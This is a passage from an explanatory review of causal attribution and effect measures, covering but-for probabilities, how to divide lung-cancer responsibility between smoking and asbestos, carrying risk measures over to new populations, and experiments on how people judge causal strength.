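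Such a calculation can also be very sensitive to small errors in the death rates. In the invented example, if the death rate without the drug were 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, then 30 of the 2,000 patients would have died without it, as many as actually did. Under monotonicity, the but-for probability for Mr. A would then be 0. When few people have both C and E, a court would need very precise death rates, from a trial and a survey of the same population, before relying on the result.

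### When the outcome is partly a matter of chance

The calculations so far assume that each person either would or would not have shown the effect without C. Watson and Beckers consider irreducibly random outcomes instead. In the main example, suppose that no hidden variable distinguishes the cases, and that each case has a 60% chance of showing the effect with C and a 20% chance without it. If C had been absent in a case that showed the effect, the outcome would have been a new random draw. The effect would then have been absent with probability 1 − P0, or 0.8, compared with 0.667 under the noisy-OR model.

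This but-for probability does not depend on P1. It is still 0.8 if C makes no difference and the effect occurs in 20% of cases either way. Similarly, someone who wins a coin toss using the left hand would have lost half the time using the right hand, although the choice of hand did not affect the chances. With irreducible chance, a but-for probability above one half is therefore not evidence that C was responsible, and courts could not keep the same threshold.

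Watson and Beckers also study a mixture of hidden differences and chance. They replace monotonicity with a weaker assumption, *stochastic monotonicity*, which is that C never lowers anyone's probability of showing the effect. If there is no confounding, their bounds become

1 − P0/P1 ≤ but-for probability ≤ 1 − (P0/P1) × P0/(1 − P1 + P0)

In the main example, this probability ranges from 0.667 to 0.889. The upper end comes from a case like the following. Suppose 40% of people show the effect if and only if C is present, and the other 60% have a one-third chance of showing it with or without C. Among 100 people with C, 60 show the effect, and 40 of these are in the group that responds to C. The other 20 show it by chance, and without C the effect would not have recurred in two thirds of them, about 13.3. That gives about 53.3 of 60, or 0.889.

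For the chemical with rates of 72% and 40%, the range is 0.44 to 0.67, and if there are no hidden differences, the value is 0.6. Whether the claimant's case passes the threshold would then depend on how much of the illness is pure chance, which cannot be determined from the frequencies.

Watson and Beckers apply the same ideas to the opposite question, whether a treatment harms patients who would have recovered without it. In their example, 49% of patients in a trial recover with treatment and 21% without. A doctor will treat only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. With these recovery rates, the probability of harm must be below 0.14. The trial alone shows only that it is at most 0.21. A survey of patients who chose for themselves lowers the limit to 0.16, and assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers it to 0.115, so the doctor can treat. Watson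 and Beckers add that if outcomes are partly random, almost every treatment has some probability of harm in this sense, even one that raises every patient's chance of recovery. A threshold chosen with deterministic models in mind is then stricter than intended.

Other assumptions can narrow the range from both ends. One is that every hidden state leaves some minimum amount of chance in whether the effect occurs. Watson and Beckers fitted a model to data on the education and income of 48,842 people, then hid the age variable to create confounding. The range for the but-for probability was 0.344 wide without assumptions and 0.069 wide when they used the correct minimum, about 0.12. In practice nobody knows the correct minimum, and assuming one that is too high can produce a range that excludes the true value.

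### Using a fuller record of the case

Investigators often know more than that C and E occurred, such as what happened in between. Suppose that C influences E only through M, and that M occurs in 60% of cases with C and 30% of cases without it. E occurs in 80% of cases with M and 20% of cases without it. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) uses these numbers to work out the but-for probability for a case in which C, M and E all occurred.

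Without C, M would still have occurred with probability at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If M had not occurred, E would still have occurred with probability at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The probability that E would have occurred without C is therefore at most 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.625, so the but-for probability is at least 0.375. Its upper limit is 1, because C and M may also prevent their effects in some cases.

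Without a record of M, the rates of E would be 0.56 with C and 0.38 without it, and the lower limit would be 0.32. The record matters more if C and M never prevent their effects. The but-for probability is then exactly 0.375 when M occurred and 0 when it did not, because a cause that works only through M cannot have produced E without it. The 0.32 figure is an average over these two kinds of case.

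Zhou and Sun extend this to larger networks, such as an industrial reactor that shuts down after a cooling fault and a change in the material fed into it. In one network of five variables, a complete record gives a range from 0.200 to 1.000. Assuming that the exposure and the intermediate variables never act preventively reduces this to 0.200 to 0.452. A court could reject causation on the balance of probabilities only with the narrower range. The method requires each variable to have its own unobserved causes, independent of the others. It also requires the complete record, because knowing only some of the variables can make the unobserved causes dependent, as selecting people with a cough did in the asbestos example.

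Data on an intermediate variable from other cases can narrow the range for the but-for probability, even when nobody recorded that variable in the case being decided. Dawid and colleagues start from a trial in which 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it, so the but-for probability for someone who took aspirin and recovered is between 0.6 and 1. Suppose that aspirin works only by causing some change in the body, which occurs in 25% of people who take it and 2.5% of people who don't, and that 90% of people with the change recover, compared with 10% of the others. The upper limit then falls to 0.76, because some people recover for reasons unrelated to the change, while the lower limit stays at 0.6. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with any judge who has to decide a case where the best evidence gives a range from 0.4 to 0.8.

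### Dividing responsibility between two exposures

Sometimes there are two known exposures and two possible defendants. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data on men in Telemark, Norway, who were asked about smoking and workplace asbestos exposure in a screening programme in 1982 and 1983. The table shows how many developed lung cancer.

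| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmokers | 6 of 5,057 (0.12%) | 5 of 749 (0.67%) |
| Smokers | 118 of 12,383 (0.95%) | 141 of 3,130 (4.51%) |

If smoking, asbestos and the background causes worked independently, about 1.5% of men with both exposures would have developed cancer. The actual rate is three times as high, so under Novick and Cheng's approach the combination is a strong cause in its own right.

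For a man with both exposures and lung cancer, the but-for probability is 1 − 0.67/4.51 = 0.85 for smoking and 1 − 0.95/4.51 = 0.79 for asbestos. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because, as Dawid and colleagues point out, one cancer can depend on both exposures, so it need not have a single cause.

Assuming no confounding and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, Luo and colleagues calculate how the cancers among men with both exposures could divide.

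| When the man would have had cancer | Share of cancers |
|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 66.7% to 78.9% |
| With smoking, whether or not he had asbestos exposure | 6.3% to 18.5% |
| With asbestos, whether or not he smoked | 0% to 12.2% |
| With either exposure | 0% to 12.2% |
| Even with neither | 2.6% |

The lower limit in the top row follows from the but-for probabilities. Smoking was necessary for 85.2% of these cancers and asbestos for 78.9%, while 97.4% needed at least one of the two exposures. So at least 85.2 + 78.9 − 97.4 = 66.7% needed both.

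Luo and colleagues get a single figure for each row by using another outcome, body weight, and assuming that its distribution differs between the kinds of men. The survey did not include body weight, so they simulated it. Their estimate of 71% for the top row therefore illustrates the method and is not a finding about Telemark. The Telemark data support only the ranges.

They then divide responsibility between a tobacco company and an asbestos company. Each company takes all of the cancers that only its own product explains, and half of the cancers that needed both exposures or that either would have caused. This gives 51.8% to smoking and 45.5% to asbestos, with the remaining 2.6% going to other causes. (The paper's worked example prints the two companies' figures the wrong way round.)

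These shares do not depend on the simulated variable. Raising the top row by one percentage point lowers the smoking row and the asbestos row by one point each and raises the "either exposure" row by one point. Each company gains half a point twice and loses one point, so its share stays the same anywhere within the ranges. The shares do depend on the cancer rates, and the rate for nonsmokers exposed to asbestos comes from only five cases. With eight cases, the but-for probability for smoking would fall from 0.85 to 0.76. The shares also depend on splitting the joint cases equally, a rule that a court would have to choose.

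## Applying an estimate to a different population

Researchers often want to apply an estimate to a population they didn't study. Suppose that in the population they studied, the effect occurs in 60% of cases with C and 20% of cases without C. They want to predict how often it would occur with C in a population where it occurs in 50% of cases without C. They have to assume that some measure of C's strength is the same in both populations, and different measures lead to different predictions.

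Four measures are in common use. The contrast, which epidemiologists call the risk difference, is 0.4. The risk ratio, or relative risk, is 0.6/0.2 = 3. The odds ratio is 6, and the causal power is 0.5. The table shows how often the effect would occur with C at three new base rates if each measure in turn stayed the same.

| Measure that stays the same | Base rate 0 | Base rate 0.1 | Base rate 0.5 |
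|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Risk ratio, 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 (impossible) |
| Odds ratio, 6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Causal power, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Suppose the effect has a probability of 0.5 without C in the new population. A risk difference of 0.4 predicts a probability of 0.9 with C. A risk ratio of 3 predicts 1.5, which is not a possible probability. An odds ratio of 6 raises the odds from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of 6/7. With a causal power of 0.5, C produces the effect in half of the 50 cases per 100 that would otherwise lack it, which adds 25 cases per 100 and gives a probability of 0.75.

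All four measures fit the original data exactly, so more data from the original population would not show which one to use. At a base rate of 0.5 their predictions differ, so at most one can be right. A risk ratio of 3 cannot hold where the base rate is above one third, and a risk difference of 0.4 cannot hold above 0.6. The odds ratio and causal power always predict a rate between 0 and 1. But the odds ratio, like the risk ratio, implies that C has no effect where no other cause is present, which would be strange for a cause like smoking.

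### What has to stay the same

Causal power gives the right prediction under the noisy-OR model if C would succeed in the same share of cases in both populations and its success is independent of the background in both. The same share is not enough without independence. Suppose the background produces the effect in half of the cases in the new population, and C would also succeed in half. Introducing C would leave the rate at 0.5 if these are the same cases, but would raise it to 1 if they are the other half.

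The prediction needs only that, among cases that would otherwise lack the effect, C produces it equally often in both populations. Independence is a reason to expect this, because the cases in which the background causes don't produce the effect are then typical of all cases, however many of them there are. An unobserved preventer can make the prediction wrong even if C's power is the same in both populations. If a preventer independently blocks the effect in 20% of cases in each population, C's power is 0.67 and the rate in the new population would be 0.70, not 0.75.

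*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, taken from Huitfeldt, of a cause that meets the conditions. In an imaginary trial, researchers force a random group of people to play one round of Russian roulette and count deaths from any cause over the next 28 days. The game kills one player in six, whatever the player's health. As a result, 17.5% die in a group where 1% would otherwise die, and 50% die in a group where 40% would otherwise die. The survival ratio is 5/6 in both groups, but the risk ratio falls from 17.5 in the first group to 1.25 in the second, and the odds ratio falls from 21 to 1.5. We know how the game kills, so we can see that the loaded chamber has nothing to do with the player's health. Researchers studying a drug have to argue that its effect is also unrelated to the patient's health.

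### Sheps's rule

In 1958, Sheps proposed comparing the numbers of people who escape the effect when a treatment raises the risk, and the numbers affected when it lowers the risk. According to Huitfeldt, her examples were smoking and the polio vaccine. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children get polio, and 10 of every 100,000 vaccinated ones. If the vaccine never causes polio, the 80% fall in cases is the share of would-be cases it prevented. The number of children without polio rises by 0.04%, but this is not the share of any group that the vaccine could have helped. Similarly, the percentage fall in survivors due to smoking is the share of people killed among those who would have lived if they had not smoked.

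Sheps's general principle, which Colnet and colleagues quote, was that the denominator should be the "persons who could have been affected by the factor in question". Figures that Colnet and colleagues take from 1990s research on drugs for high blood pressure fit the rule for a treatment that lowers risk. Without treatment, about 20% of patients with moderately high pressure had a stroke within five years, compared with 1.5% of patients with mildly high pressure. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, but the risk difference was −0.08 in the first and −0.006 in the second.

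Sheps explains what a measure means in one population, but not why it should have the same value in another. Whether it does depends on why some people respond to a treatment and others do not.

### Penicillin and its switches

Huitfeldt and colleagues answer this with a model that epidemiologists call sufficient causes, or causal pies. Each pie is a set of factors, and a person has the outcome if every factor in at least one pie is present. They apply the model to penicillin, which can cause anaphylaxis and prevent rheumatic fever.

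Some pies for anaphylaxis do not include penicillin, and these produce the background risk. Others might consist of penicillin and a certain gene, or penicillin, a second gene and some further factor. Huitfeldt and colleagues call the combination of everything in such a pie except penicillin a switch pattern. It plays the part of the link variable, because penicillin causes anaphylaxis in exactly the people who have one. Suppose that the switches are independent of the background and that penicillin never prevents anaphylaxis. A patient who takes penicillin then avoids anaphylaxis only by escaping the background causes and also lacking a switch, so

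1 − P1 = (1 − P0) × (share of patients without a switch)

The survival ratio is therefore the share of patients without a switch. It is the same in any two groups where switches are equally common, even if one group has far more anaphylaxis from other causes. If switches are not equally common, researchers can record whatever predicts the relevant genes and estimate the survival ratio separately for each kind of patient.

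The same reasoning can make the risk ratio constant, but it takes a different kind of switch.

| What happens in people with the switch | Effect on risk | Measure that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The drug always produces the outcome | raises it | survival ratio |
| The outcome never occurs without the drug | raises it | risk ratio |
| The drug always prevents the outcome | lowers it | risk ratio |
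| The outcome always occurs without the drug | lowers it | survival ratio |

For anaphylaxis, the second row would require a gene that protects its carriers from every allergic reaction, including those to bee stings and peanuts, as long as they never take penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The impossible rate of 1.50 has the same explanation. A constant risk ratio of 3 would mean that two thirds of people are protected whenever C is absent, so the base rate could never exceed one third.

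For rheumatic fever, the third row is the plausible one, because some strains of the bacterium are susceptible to penicillin. The fourth row would require a strain that always leads to rheumatic fever unless the patient takes penicillin, whatever the immune system does. So the model supports Sheps's choice in both directions.

Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason for the asymmetry. Almost none of our ancestors took penicillin, so a gene that matters only in people who take it could persist in part of the population. A gene that prevented all anaphylaxis in people who don't take it would have spread to everybody long ago. The argument is speculative, and they accept that it does not cover exposures with no "default" state, such as sex, for which they know of no stable measure. They also exclude treatments that lower the risk of death from any cause, since hardly any drug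 can guarantee survival.

### The switch relative risk

Researchers may not know in advance whether a treatment raises or lowers the risk. The switch relative risk, the combined measure that ranges from −1 to 1, applies Sheps's rule automatically. If its value is θ, the predicted rate in a new population is

1 − (1 − P0)(1 − θ) if θ is positive

P0(1 + θ) if θ is negative

For the main example, this gives 0.75 at a base rate of 0.5, as in the first table. For the headache drug, whose θ is −0.67, the predicted headache rate is 10% in a group where 30% would have a headache without the drug.

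Standard medical practice already follows the rule for benefits. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a manual for people who review trials, tells clinicians to multiply a patient's baseline risk by the risk ratio. Standard practice and the rule differ for harms. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite a nationwide Israeli study in which Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient whose baseline risk is 1%, far above average, the risk ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. The survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, predicts 1.0027%. A doctor might advise against the vaccine based on the first figure, but would hardly be concerned by the second, an increase of only 0.0027 percentage points.

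The risk ratio could be right only if the vaccine caused myocarditis in about 2.2% of such patients who would otherwise not get it, some 800 times the share in the study. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that susceptibility to the vaccine may be associated with a high baseline risk, but doubt that the association is strong enough to bring the true figure near 3.2%.

### When susceptibility goes with background risk

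When the effect is common, a much weaker connection can matter. Suppose some people are prone to the effect, whether from C or from other causes, and that C acts independently of the other causes both among these people and among everyone else.

| | Rate without C | Rate with C | Cheng's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone people | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Other people | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.45 |
| Original population, 20% prone | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
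| New population, 80% prone | 0.50 | 0.885 | 0.77 |

The original population is the one in the main example. Carrying over the estimate of 0.50 predicts a rate of 0.75 in the new population, but the true rate is 0.885. Carrying over the risk difference instead predicts 0.90, which is closer, but only by luck.

Huitfeldt and colleagues reply that researchers should record markers of general susceptibility, such as a history of allergic reactions, and estimate the survival ratio separately for people with and without them. Applying 0.95 to the prone people and 0.45 to the others gives exactly 0.885. If nobody has recorded a marker, a sensitivity analysis can show how far the prediction might be off.

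### Treatments that both cause and prevent

The rule also assumes that a treatment works in only one direction. Colnet and colleagues mention a seat belt that protects tall people but, because of its design, might harm short ones. They write the general case as

P1 = P0 + (1 − P0)g − P0h

where g is the share of would-be escapers in whom the treatment produces the effect, and h is the share of would-be cases in whom it prevents the effect. Two frequencies cannot determine both. In the main example, any h from 0 to 1 fits the data if g = 0.5 + 0.25h. If both shares are the same in the new population, the rate there will be 0.75 − 0.375h. With h at 0.1 the rate is 0.71, close to the simple prediction. With h at 1 it is 0.375, so a treatment that raised the rate in one population would lower it in the other.

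This supports Huitfeldt and colleagues' reply that the survival ratio stays approximately stable if very few people respond in the opposite direction. It doesn't help when nobody knows whether such people are few. If height or some other recorded characteristic separates the people the treatment helps from those it harms, researchers can again analyse the two groups separately.

### The case for odds ratios and risk differences

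Many statisticians prefer the odds ratio. It never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%, and it gives the same prediction whether one counts deaths or survivors, because switching between them only inverts the ratio. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, also assumes a constant odds ratio. In 2020 Doi and colleagues claimed that the odds ratio does not depend on the baseline risk.

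Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that a constant odds ratio cannot result from equal shares of people responding to the cause in each population. Suppose C raises the rate of the effect from 0.2 to 0.6 in one population and from 0.5 to 0.857 in another of the same size. The odds ratio is 6 in both. If this were because equal shares of both populations respond to C, the same share of the combined population would respond too, and the odds ratio there would also be 6. But in the combined population the rate rises from 0.35 to 0.729, and the odds ratio is 5. Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value in a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the parts. The survival ratio is collapsible but the odds ratio is not. For example, if C has a power of 0.5 in both populations, it has a power of 0.5 in the two combined.

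The odds ratio may still be stable in some cases. Daniel, Farewell and Huitfeldt (2024), in *‘Does God toss logistic coins?’ and other questions*, describe mechanisms in which sufficient causes are associated in a particular way and logistic regression is the correct model. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026), on comparing treatments across trials, finds that if the logistic model is right, the odds ratio for people with given characteristics can carry over, but the odds ratio for a whole population does not. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) warns that accounting for everything that changes the treatment's effect is not enough, because the odds ratio may still fail to carry over when factors that change only the baseline risk differ. These factors do not affect a risk ratio within a subgroup.

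Colnet and colleagues argue for the risk difference instead. They prove that, among collapsible measures, it is essentially the only one that separates the treatment's effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. In the table, the risk difference is 0.38 for prone people and 0.405 for others. Averaging these for the new population requires only the two groups' shares, and gives 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.385. Averaging the survival ratios also requires knowing how many people in each group would escape the effect without C.

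The theorem is about averaging, however, and assumes that the effect within each subgroup does not depend on the baseline risk. Colnet and colleagues point out that Russian roulette violates this assumption, because its risk difference shrinks towards zero as other causes of death become more common. For yes-or-no outcomes with effects in one direction, they recommend using the measures that Sheps recommended, within subgroups.

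### Recent evidence and methods

There is little evidence about which measure is stable across populations. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Deeks as convincing support for the risk ratio when treatments reduce risk, but leave testing the survival ratio for harmful treatments to future work. Stability is hard to compare across measures because standard tests detect variation more easily on some scales than on others. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) cites a 2024 study of many trials by Murad and colleagues, which found that relative effects often differ between populations with different baseline risks.

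Most of the newer work therefore states the assumption explicitly instead of settling on one measure. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to carry a trial's result to a target population. Researchers can assume that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcomes in both populations, with and without treatment, or they can assume only that the chosen measure is the same for such people. The second assumption is weaker, but using it requires knowing how often the outcome occurs without treatment in the target population, which is possible if the treatment is not yet in use there. The method works for more than a dozen measures, including the survival ratio and the switch relative risk, but researchers still have to decide which measure is constant.

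*Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) uses the weaker assumption to carry the results of a screening trial to a national population. It assumes that the risk ratio is the same in each period of follow-up, and provides alternatives for the survival ratio. In *Towards the Revival of Survival Ratio* (2026), Zhao, Yan and colleagues reanalysed a prostate cancer trial and found that the survival ratio for an oestrogen treatment rose during follow-up, so a single figure applies only to a stated length of time. They also note that the survival ratio stays close to 1 when events are rare, as with myocarditis, and can hide large relative differences in risk.

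Researchers can also use different scales for different factors. *Regression by composition* (Farewell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that applies a series of transformations to the probability of an outcome. For example, age might multiply the odds of the outcome, and a drug might then multiply the probability of avoiding it. Huitfeldt, a co-author, had argued that the switch relative risk is often the best scale for carrying effects between populations. In a post announcing the paper, Huitfeldt acknowledges that others have debated this claim extensively.

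*Order Dependence in Regression by Composition* (2026), a response to the paper, examines how the order of the steps changes the result. Suppose a treatment halves the risk and also produces the outcome in a quarter of the people who would otherwise avoid it. With a base rate of 0.2, the final rate is 0.325 if the halving comes first and 0.2 if it comes second. A treatment with both kinds of influence therefore has no single risk ratio or survival ratio that can be applied to another population, and researchers need to know something about how the treatment works to choose the order.

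### Causal invariance

Ichien and Cheng argue in *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century* that such assumptions are needed outside medicine too. David Hume observed that experience is useless unless the future resembles the past. An estimate of a cause's strength is useful elsewhere only if the cause works the same way there. Ichien and Cheng call this assumption causal invariance, and think people need it to learn anything about causes that they can apply in a new setting.

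People can revise this assumption, as they can Cheng's others. If a cause is stronger or weaker in a new setting than they expected, they have reason to look for another factor that it interacts with.

*Explaining Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning*, by Cheng, Novick and colleagues, uses two groups of patients to explain why a constant contrast cannot express independent influence. In one group, everyone has a headache without a medicine and half do with it. In the other, half have a headache without it and nobody does with it. The contrast is −0.5 in both groups, but the medicine relieved half of the headaches in the first and all of them in the second. For the contrast to stay constant, the medicine would have to work better where headaches are less common, although a pill's effect in one patient cannot depend on how many other patients have headaches.

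Ichien and Cheng add a test of consistency. A drug raises the frequency of headaches from 12 in 36 patients to 30 in 36, so its contrast is 18/36 and its causal power is 27/36. They use each figure to predict the frequency in a group where nobody has headaches without the drug, then treat the prediction as new data and apply the resulting estimate to the original group. Causal power gives the original 30 in 36. The contrast gives 24 in 36, which they take as proof that this measure is logically inconsistent.

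This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on estimating the contrast by subtraction but predicting from it with the noisy-OR formula, which subtracts the overlap between the two causes. Adding the contrast to the base rate gives 12 + 18 = 30, which is consistent with how the contrast was estimated. Any measure is consistent in this way if one uses the same rule for estimation and prediction and the predicted rates are possible. So the test rules out mixing the two rules, but not the contrast itself.

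The objection to logistic regression is about which hypothesis to try first. Suppose that in another group the same drug raises headaches from 6 in 36 to 24 in 36. The odds ratio is 10 in both groups, so a researcher using logistic regression would conclude that the drug works equally well in each. Its causal power is 0.75 in the first group and 0.6 in the other, so a researcher using Cheng's formula would look for an interaction. Either researcher could be right. The odds ratio would be constant, for example, if every cause added to a single hidden quantity and the effect occurred when that quantity, plus random noise, passed a threshold.

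Ichien and Cheng accept that such hypotheses deserve consideration but object to making them the default, because they are more complicated and sometimes implausible. For example, a fertility treatment and a government limit on family size both influence whether someone becomes pregnant, but it is hard to imagine one hidden quantity through which both act.

Statisticians have their own account of a stable effect, which does not favour causal power. *Heather Battey’s invited discussion of ‘Regression by composition’ by Farewell et al* summarizes the statistician Peter McCullagh's theory, in which a treatment transforms the probability distribution that the outcome would have without treatment, in the same way for every unit. Multiplying the odds by 6 is one such transformation. Hume's point therefore shows that anyone who generalizes must hold something constant, but not that it must be causal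 power. The reason to choose causal power has to come from the particular cause, as it does with a revolver or an allergy gene.

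## How people judge causal strength

Cheng proposed the formula to describe how untrained people judge causes. She suggested that people innately believe in causal powers and use observed frequencies to estimate those powers.

The theory predicts only the order of people's ratings. A cause that raises the rate of an effect from 0.75 to 1 should get a higher rating than one that raises it from 0 to 0.25, although the contrast is the same. For causes that prevent the effect, a higher base rate should lower the rating for a given contrast. Causes with equal power should get equal ratings. If a cause makes no difference to the rate, people should conclude that it has no effect, or withhold judgment if the formula is undefined.

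People only partly follow the last prediction. In 1999 Wu and Cheng gave people short descriptions of a study and asked whether the candidate was a cause, was not a cause, or could not be judged from the information. In the undefined cases, most people said the candidate could not be judged, but about 30% said it was not a cause. In a 1997 experiment that let people decline to give a rating, only 22% declined when the effect always occurred, whether or not a possible producing cause was present. When the effect never occurred, whether or not a possible preventer was present, 35% declined.

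### Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100

Buehner and Cheng published the first systematic test of the other predictions in *Causal Induction* (1997), and Buehner, Cheng and Clifford published it in full in *A Test of the Assumption of Causal Power* (2003). One group of 52 students judged whether various rays made viruses mutate, and another group of 57 judged whether various vaccines protected rats from disease. For each ray or vaccine, the students saw 16 laboratory records one at a time, eight with the cause and eight without. They then rated how strongly it caused or prevented the effect, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (every time). The table shows the average ratings when the cause changed the rate of the effect by 0.25.

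| Causal power | Rating if the cause raised the rate | Rating if the cause lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34 | 21 |
| 0.33 | 46 | 43 |
| 0.50 | 47 | 59 |
| 1.00 | 58 | 72 |

The contrast is the same in every row, so a person who judged by the contrast would rate every row the same. The ratings instead rise with causal power in both columns, as Cheng predicted.

Other results did not fit the theory. Four of the rays had a power of 1, but their ratings fell from 89 to 58 as the contrast fell from 1 to 0.25. The students also gave positive ratings to rays that made no difference. The average rating was 9 when viruses mutated in none of the dishes, with or without the ray, and 43 when they mutated in six of eight dishes in both conditions. People tend to see a stronger causal relation when the outcome is common, which psychologists call *outcome density bias*.

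Lober and Shanks examined these failures in six experiments published in 2000, in which people judged whether a fictitious chemical caused mutations in DNA. The first three presented 56 or 60 cases one at a time. In the first, the chemicals all had a power of 0.7 and their contrasts ranged from 0.23 to 0.7. In the second, the power was always 1. Ratings rose with the contrast in both experiments, although power stayed the same. In the third, the contrast was always 0.4 and ratings rose with power, as Cheng would expect. In the other three experiments, people saw the same frequencies in summary form, and their ratings mostly followed the contrast. Lober and Shanks concluded that their results "unequivocally contradicted" Cheng's theory.

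#### Learning by association

Lober and Shanks preferred the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed in 1972 to explain how animals learn that a light signals a shock. After each case, the learner changes the strength of every cause that was present:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − expected outcome)

The outcome is 1 if the effect occurred and 0 if it did not, and the expected outcome is the sum of the strengths of all the causes present. If there is one candidate cause and the background is constant, the candidate's strength eventually settles at the contrast, provided the learning rate is the same whether or not the effect occurs.

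People's ratings change as they see more cases, even if the frequencies stay the same, and they depend on the order of the cases. When the contrast is zero, ratings at first rise and then fall back. The model also explains these effects because its learner adjusts after every case, whereas Cheng's formula uses only the frequencies.

If the learning rate depends on whether the effect occurs, the model can reproduce the influence of the base rate for rays or for vaccines, but not for both with the same rates. If the rate is 0.3 when the effect occurs and 0.8 when it does not, a ray that raises the frequency of mutation from 0 to 0.25 ends with a strength of 0.11, and one that raises it from 0.75 to 1 ends with 0.47. This order matches people's ratings. But a vaccine that lowers the frequency of disease from 1 to 0.75 gets a strength of −0.47, and one that lowers it from 0.25 to 0 gets −0.11,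 although people rated the second vaccine as much stronger. Exchanging the two learning rates corrects the order for vaccines but makes it wrong for rays.

Lober and Shanks argued that the two cover stories might justify different learning rates, because a disease and a mutation may not be equally striking. This was reasonable, since different students had judged the rays and the vaccines, but an experiment with both kinds of cause in one story could test it.

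#### Results that fit neither measure

In *Causal Judgements That Violate the Predictions of the Power PC Theory*, Vallee-Tourangeau, Murphy and Drew (1997) asked 24 students about mice exposed to radiation and injected with hormones that might cause or prevent abnormal cell growth. All the mice received one hormone, and some received a second. The students rated each hormone from −100 to 100.

In the first experiment, the second hormone had a power of 1 in every condition. Its ratings rose with the contrast, from 62 at a contrast of 0.17 to 86 at 0.83. In the second experiment, the power was 0.5.

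| Abnormal growth with the second hormone | Without it | Contrast | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | −0.5 | −10 |
| 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | −0.1 | −50 |

Neither power nor the contrast explains these ratings. People gave stronger ratings to the hormones with the smaller contrasts, whether those hormones caused or prevented abnormal growth. They seem instead to have responded to how often the mice with both hormones were ill. A mixture of people who judge by power and people who judge by the contrast could not produce this pattern, because the first group would rate the two hormones that caused abnormal growth equally and the second would rate the one with the larger contrast higher.

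### Changing the question

Buehner and colleagues thought the rating scale was ambiguous. Suppose a ray raises the frequency of mutation from 2 in 8 to 6 in 8. A person who is asked how strongly the ray causes mutation may think of the difference it made in these dishes, which is 50 percentage points, or of how often it would cause mutation in dishes where nothing else does, which is two thirds of the time. Both answers are sensible, and a person could give the first while knowing the second.

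To check this, they sorted the students into two groups by the pattern of their ratings. For the rays, 33 students rated mainly by power and 19 by the contrast. For the vaccines, 23 rated mainly by power and 34 by the contrast. An average over two such groups would rise with both power and contrast, as the actual averages did. This is only suggestive, because the procedure produces two groups even if there aren't two kinds of people.

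The next experiment replaced the scale with a more precise question. Fifty-one students read about ten allergy medicines that might cause or prevent headaches as a side effect. For each medicine, a screen showed 36 patients who took it and 36 who did not, as smiling or frowning faces. The instructions said that patients were assigned at random. Students who thought a medicine caused headaches then estimated how many of 100 people without headaches would have one if they took it. Those who thought it prevented headaches estimated how many of 100 people with headaches would lose them if they took it.

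| Headaches with the medicine | Without it | Contrast | Causal power | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 30 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 27 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 18 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |

The median answers match causal power exactly, and the answers for preventive medicines showed the same pattern. The first and third rows are the most informative because the first medicine has more power and the third has the larger contrast. Thirty-nine students gave the first the higher number, and 11 gave it to the third. The outcome density bias also disappeared. Nearly everyone said a medicine had no effect when headaches were equally common with and without it, whether a third or two thirds of patients had them. About a quarter of the students were within ten points of causal power on all ten medicines, and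 no one followed any other rule as consistently.

Both kinds of medicine appeared in the same story, so differences between stories could no longer explain the opposite effects of the base rate. But the experiment had also changed several other things, including the question, the display and the reminder about random assignment, so it was unclear which of them mattered.

#### One case at a time

When 31 students in Sheffield saw the same kind of information one patient at a time, their answers were noisier. The median answer for the medicine with a power of 0.5 was only 20. Twenty students still gave the medicine with more power a higher number than the one with the larger contrast, and 10 did the reverse, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some students again thought a medicine had an effect when it made no difference.

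Buehner and colleagues suspected that these students had misremembered the frequencies. In a final experiment with 16 students, after a student had judged a medicine, they sometimes asked whether headaches had been more common, less common or equally common among the patients who took it. Nine students thought there had been a difference for at least one of the two ineffective medicines. The other seven saw no difference and judged that neither medicine had any effect. Buehner and colleagues conclude that the bias comes entirely from misperceived frequencies. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 16 people, especially because the question about frequencies came after the judgment. Students who had just said that a medicine caused headaches may have answered to be consistent.

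#### What the better question measures

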